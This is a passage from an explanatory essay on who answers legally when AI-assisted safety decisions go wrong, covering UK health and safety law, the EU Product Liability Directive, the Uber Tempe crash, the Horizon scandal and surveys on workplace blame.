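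The shift supervisor who approved the bypass on the first tank would almost certainly be treated like the bookshop manager. The plant manager is a harder case. HSE asks whether a manager had effective control, knew or should have known the circumstances, failed to take obvious steps and had earlier warnings. She could have ordered the test, and she had the assessor's rejection when she extended the interval. If she also decides safety policy for the company, her signed acceptance would be strong evidence of consent.

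Directors above her can't avoid a charge of neglect by arranging the business so that they remain ignorant, according to case law noted in HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers*. A board that tells managers not to report rejected assessments would be doing this. HSE's *Prosecution of individuals* also tells enforcers to examine the part that each director and manager in the management chain played.

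Courts do punish individuals. *Section 7 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, an article by the law firm Weightmans, mentions a site supervisor who pleaded guilty after renovation work exposed pupils and staff at a Bristol primary school to asbestos. *Half a century of safety enforcement* (2025), by the law firm Hill Dickinson, found two prison sentences, one suspended, among the cases that HSE reported in February 2025. A court can also disqualify a convicted director for up to fifteen years. If the technician had died, prosecutors could have considered charging an individual with gross negligence manslaughter, but corporate manslaughter applies only to organisations.

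US law also leaves the main duty with the employer. National Law Review's *Implementing AI as a Safety Program Ally in Manufacturing Settings* explains that an employer can't pass its duty under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to a vendor or an algorithm.

### False safety information and defective products

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. It would not apply to the tank, but it shows how directly criminal law can target safety records. Under section 24, a regulated company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false or misleading safety information. Section 25 creates a more serious offence if death or serious injury follows. Under the Act, a nominated individual answers for the information and can also be prosecuted. In June 2025 the government planned to implement the whole Act in the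 second half of 2027, so a company should check which sections are in force before relying on them.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, concerns compensation and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It doesn't apply in Great Britain, but if the tank were in the Netherlands and the company had bought its AI tool in 2027, the burnt technician could claim against the tool's supplier without proving carelessness. He would have to show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, and could argue that the tool's default assumption of a perfect test was the defect.

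If he presents a plausible claim, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- the supplier fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use

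The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the technician shows they are likely. The supplier can rebut each presumption. The maintenance manager's approval doesn't reduce what the supplier owes the technician, though national law may let the supplier recover part of the money from the company. The company can't use the directive to recover the cost of its own tank, because only individuals can claim and damage to property used only for professional purposes isn't covered.

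The right to disclosure helps only if the evidence exists. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article written with Ana Jankov, Piernot points out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents or settings.

For the person who approved the interval, the rules come to this:

| Law | The manager who approved the AI's recommendation | The company or the tool's supplier |
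|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act, sections 2 and 3 | No | The company, as employer |
| Section 7 | Yes, if he failed to take reasonable care | No |
| Section 37 | Only if he has real authority over company policy | The company must have committed an offence |
| Automated Vehicles Act, section 24 | Only in a self-driving business, and normally only as the nominated individual | The self-driving company |
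| Product Liability Directive | No | The supplier, or the company if it made or substantially modified the product |

### The Tempe collision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

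The NTSB's 2019 report found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Ryan and colleagues explain that each change erased the history of her movement, so the system could not predict her path. It recognised the danger with just over a second left, but its designers had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. It sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the car maker's emergency braking while the automated system was driving.

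The safety driver had been looking down at her phone until about a second before the collision. At 70 km/h a car covers about 109 m in 5.6 seconds, and a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds can normally stop on a dry road in about 56 m. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and lack of protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It traced all three to a weak safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight and found that the pedestrian, Herzberg, had contributed by crossing away from a crosswalk. Federal rules made a company's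 safety assessment voluntary.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. The safety driver faced a charge of negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

In Ryan and colleagues' responsibility diagram of the plan, Uber had to assess risks, train the driver and check that she was paying attention; the system had to warn of a collision; and the driver had to monitor for danger and intervene. Their diagram of the accident marks the warning as late and the risk assessment and the driver's monitoring as insufficient. The driver is answerable for her monitoring and her late intervention, while the system is only a cause. Uber is answerable as an institution, but the diagram has no named person under it because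 the accident report named nobody. Safety reports normally leave out names on purpose, so Uber may have known internally who was answerable for what.

The driver had a real duty and did not need to understand the software to watch the road, but she looked away. Holding her to account for that lapse was defensible, and she was not simply a liability sink for the system's errors. But Uber's decisions had left her as almost the only safeguard, working alone at a monotonous job that people are known to do badly. She was the only person convicted, and nobody at Uber had to justify those decisions in court. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test civil responsibility for AI. A fairer outcome might still have held her responsible, but it would also have required someone to explain why Uber removed the second crew member and who was supposed to check that the remaining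 one stayed alert.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Detailed data showed what the system had done at Tempe, but in Britain's Post Office cases the courts trusted computer records that were wrong. The records came from Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to post office branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch and often prosecuted them. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

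In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024.

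The law of evidence had made this easier. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. The evidence a sub-postmaster needed was in error logs that Fujitsu and the Post Office held, and she couldn't ask for logs she didn't know existed.

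The Ministry of Justice collected views on reforming the presumption between January and April 2025, so anyone preparing a case should check whether the law has changed since then. A company shouldn't need a new law to avoid the same injustice.

Horizon used no AI, but a plant's decision records could mislead a court in a similar way. For example, a logged review time of fourteen seconds makes the maintenance manager look careless if the software timed only the last page he opened. The company should therefore keep a list of known faults in its record-keeping software and a log of everyone who can change the data. It should give both to anyone it accuses, without waiting to be asked.

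### Whom workers blame

*Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reported in November on a survey of whom workers would blame for an AI mistake. In September, TRADESAFE, a US supplier of workplace safety equipment, had polled 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. It published the results on 6 October, according to DeMarco in *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures*.

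Respondents saw a safety procedure that contained a mistake. The survey randomly described the procedure as written by a person, drafted by AI and then reviewed, or drafted by AI without review. In the unreviewed-draft scenario, the mistake led to a serious injury.

| Description of the procedure | Share who blamed company leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 49% |
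| AI draft, reviewed | 39% |
| AI draft, not reviewed | 56% |

For the unreviewed draft, 28% of respondents blamed leadership, 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. Tilo doesn't give the size of each group. If about 171 people saw each version, the 17-point difference between reviewed and unreviewed AI drafts has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is probably real. The 7-point difference between the unreviewed AI draft and the human one could easily be due to chance. The article also only paraphrases the questions, though the list of possible culprits can influence the answers. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in safety procedures.

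Review therefore seems to reduce the blame on the company, which may leave more for the reviewer. The survey also suggests that some of this review may not happen. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviews AI-drafted documents, compared with 23% of safety professionals, who would presumably do much of the reviewing. Only 18% of all respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in such documents.

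British business leaders gave different answers to the broader question of who is responsible when a decision based on AI goes wrong. In GWI research reported in ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 34% said responsibility was shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee using the output. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, but a supervisor who expects the company to answer for a bad AI draft may have a boss who disagrees. The supervisor and boss should settle who is responsible in the appointment letter.

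### Just culture and personal sanctions

In a just culture, people can report mistakes and concerns without fear of unfair blame. The EU's aviation reporting rules, for example, protect people for actions and decisions that match their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. A common test is whether another competent person with the same information and time might have done the same.

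Its clearest benefit is that people report more. After Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment in 2001, reports rose sharply within a year. Many workers elsewhere are less confident about reporting. In a survey described in AZoBuild's *Workers Sound Alarm On Major Industrial Disaster Risk As 'Near Misses' Increase* (2026), 53% said the economic climate made them less willing to raise safety issues or challenge leaders, and 51% believed that employers see people who raise concerns as troublemakers. Draeger Safety UK, which sells safety technology, commissioned the survey. If the second engineer stays silent about the tool's default setting, the company may not learn about it until the overflow.

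The effect of sanctions on how carefully people work depends on whether they control the danger. A penalty might persuade a safety driver to put her phone away, but it can't make a manager notice a setting that his screen doesn't display. It might also make him copy out a longer justification instead of checking the source.

Sanctions can also make people **less willing to sign**. HSE warns that unjustified or badly judged prosecutions could lead directors and senior managers to refuse explicit responsibility for safety. Engineers could react the same way, and the most careful may be the first to decline, leaving those who worry least to sign. But if signing never has consequences, the plant manager could extend the interval on the second tank a third time at no risk to herself.

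It therefore seems best to protect people who make honest mistakes and punish only conduct that the person knew was wrong or could easily have avoided. The maintenance manager who trusted an incomplete screen in November 2026 should explain his decision and help correct the tool. An operator who invents a gauge measurement deserves discipline even if nothing overflows, and so does a manager who hides an assessor's report. Judging people by their conduct, whatever the outcome, also gives them less reason to conceal a near miss.

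The company should agree on these rules with its staff before an accident and have someone outside the management line apply them. It can promise not to discipline a person who reports an honest mistake, but it can't promise that HSE or the police won't prosecute. The appointment letter should make this clear. It should also commit the company to paying for independent legal advice, because the company's lawyer represents the company, whose best defence may be that the employee was at fault.
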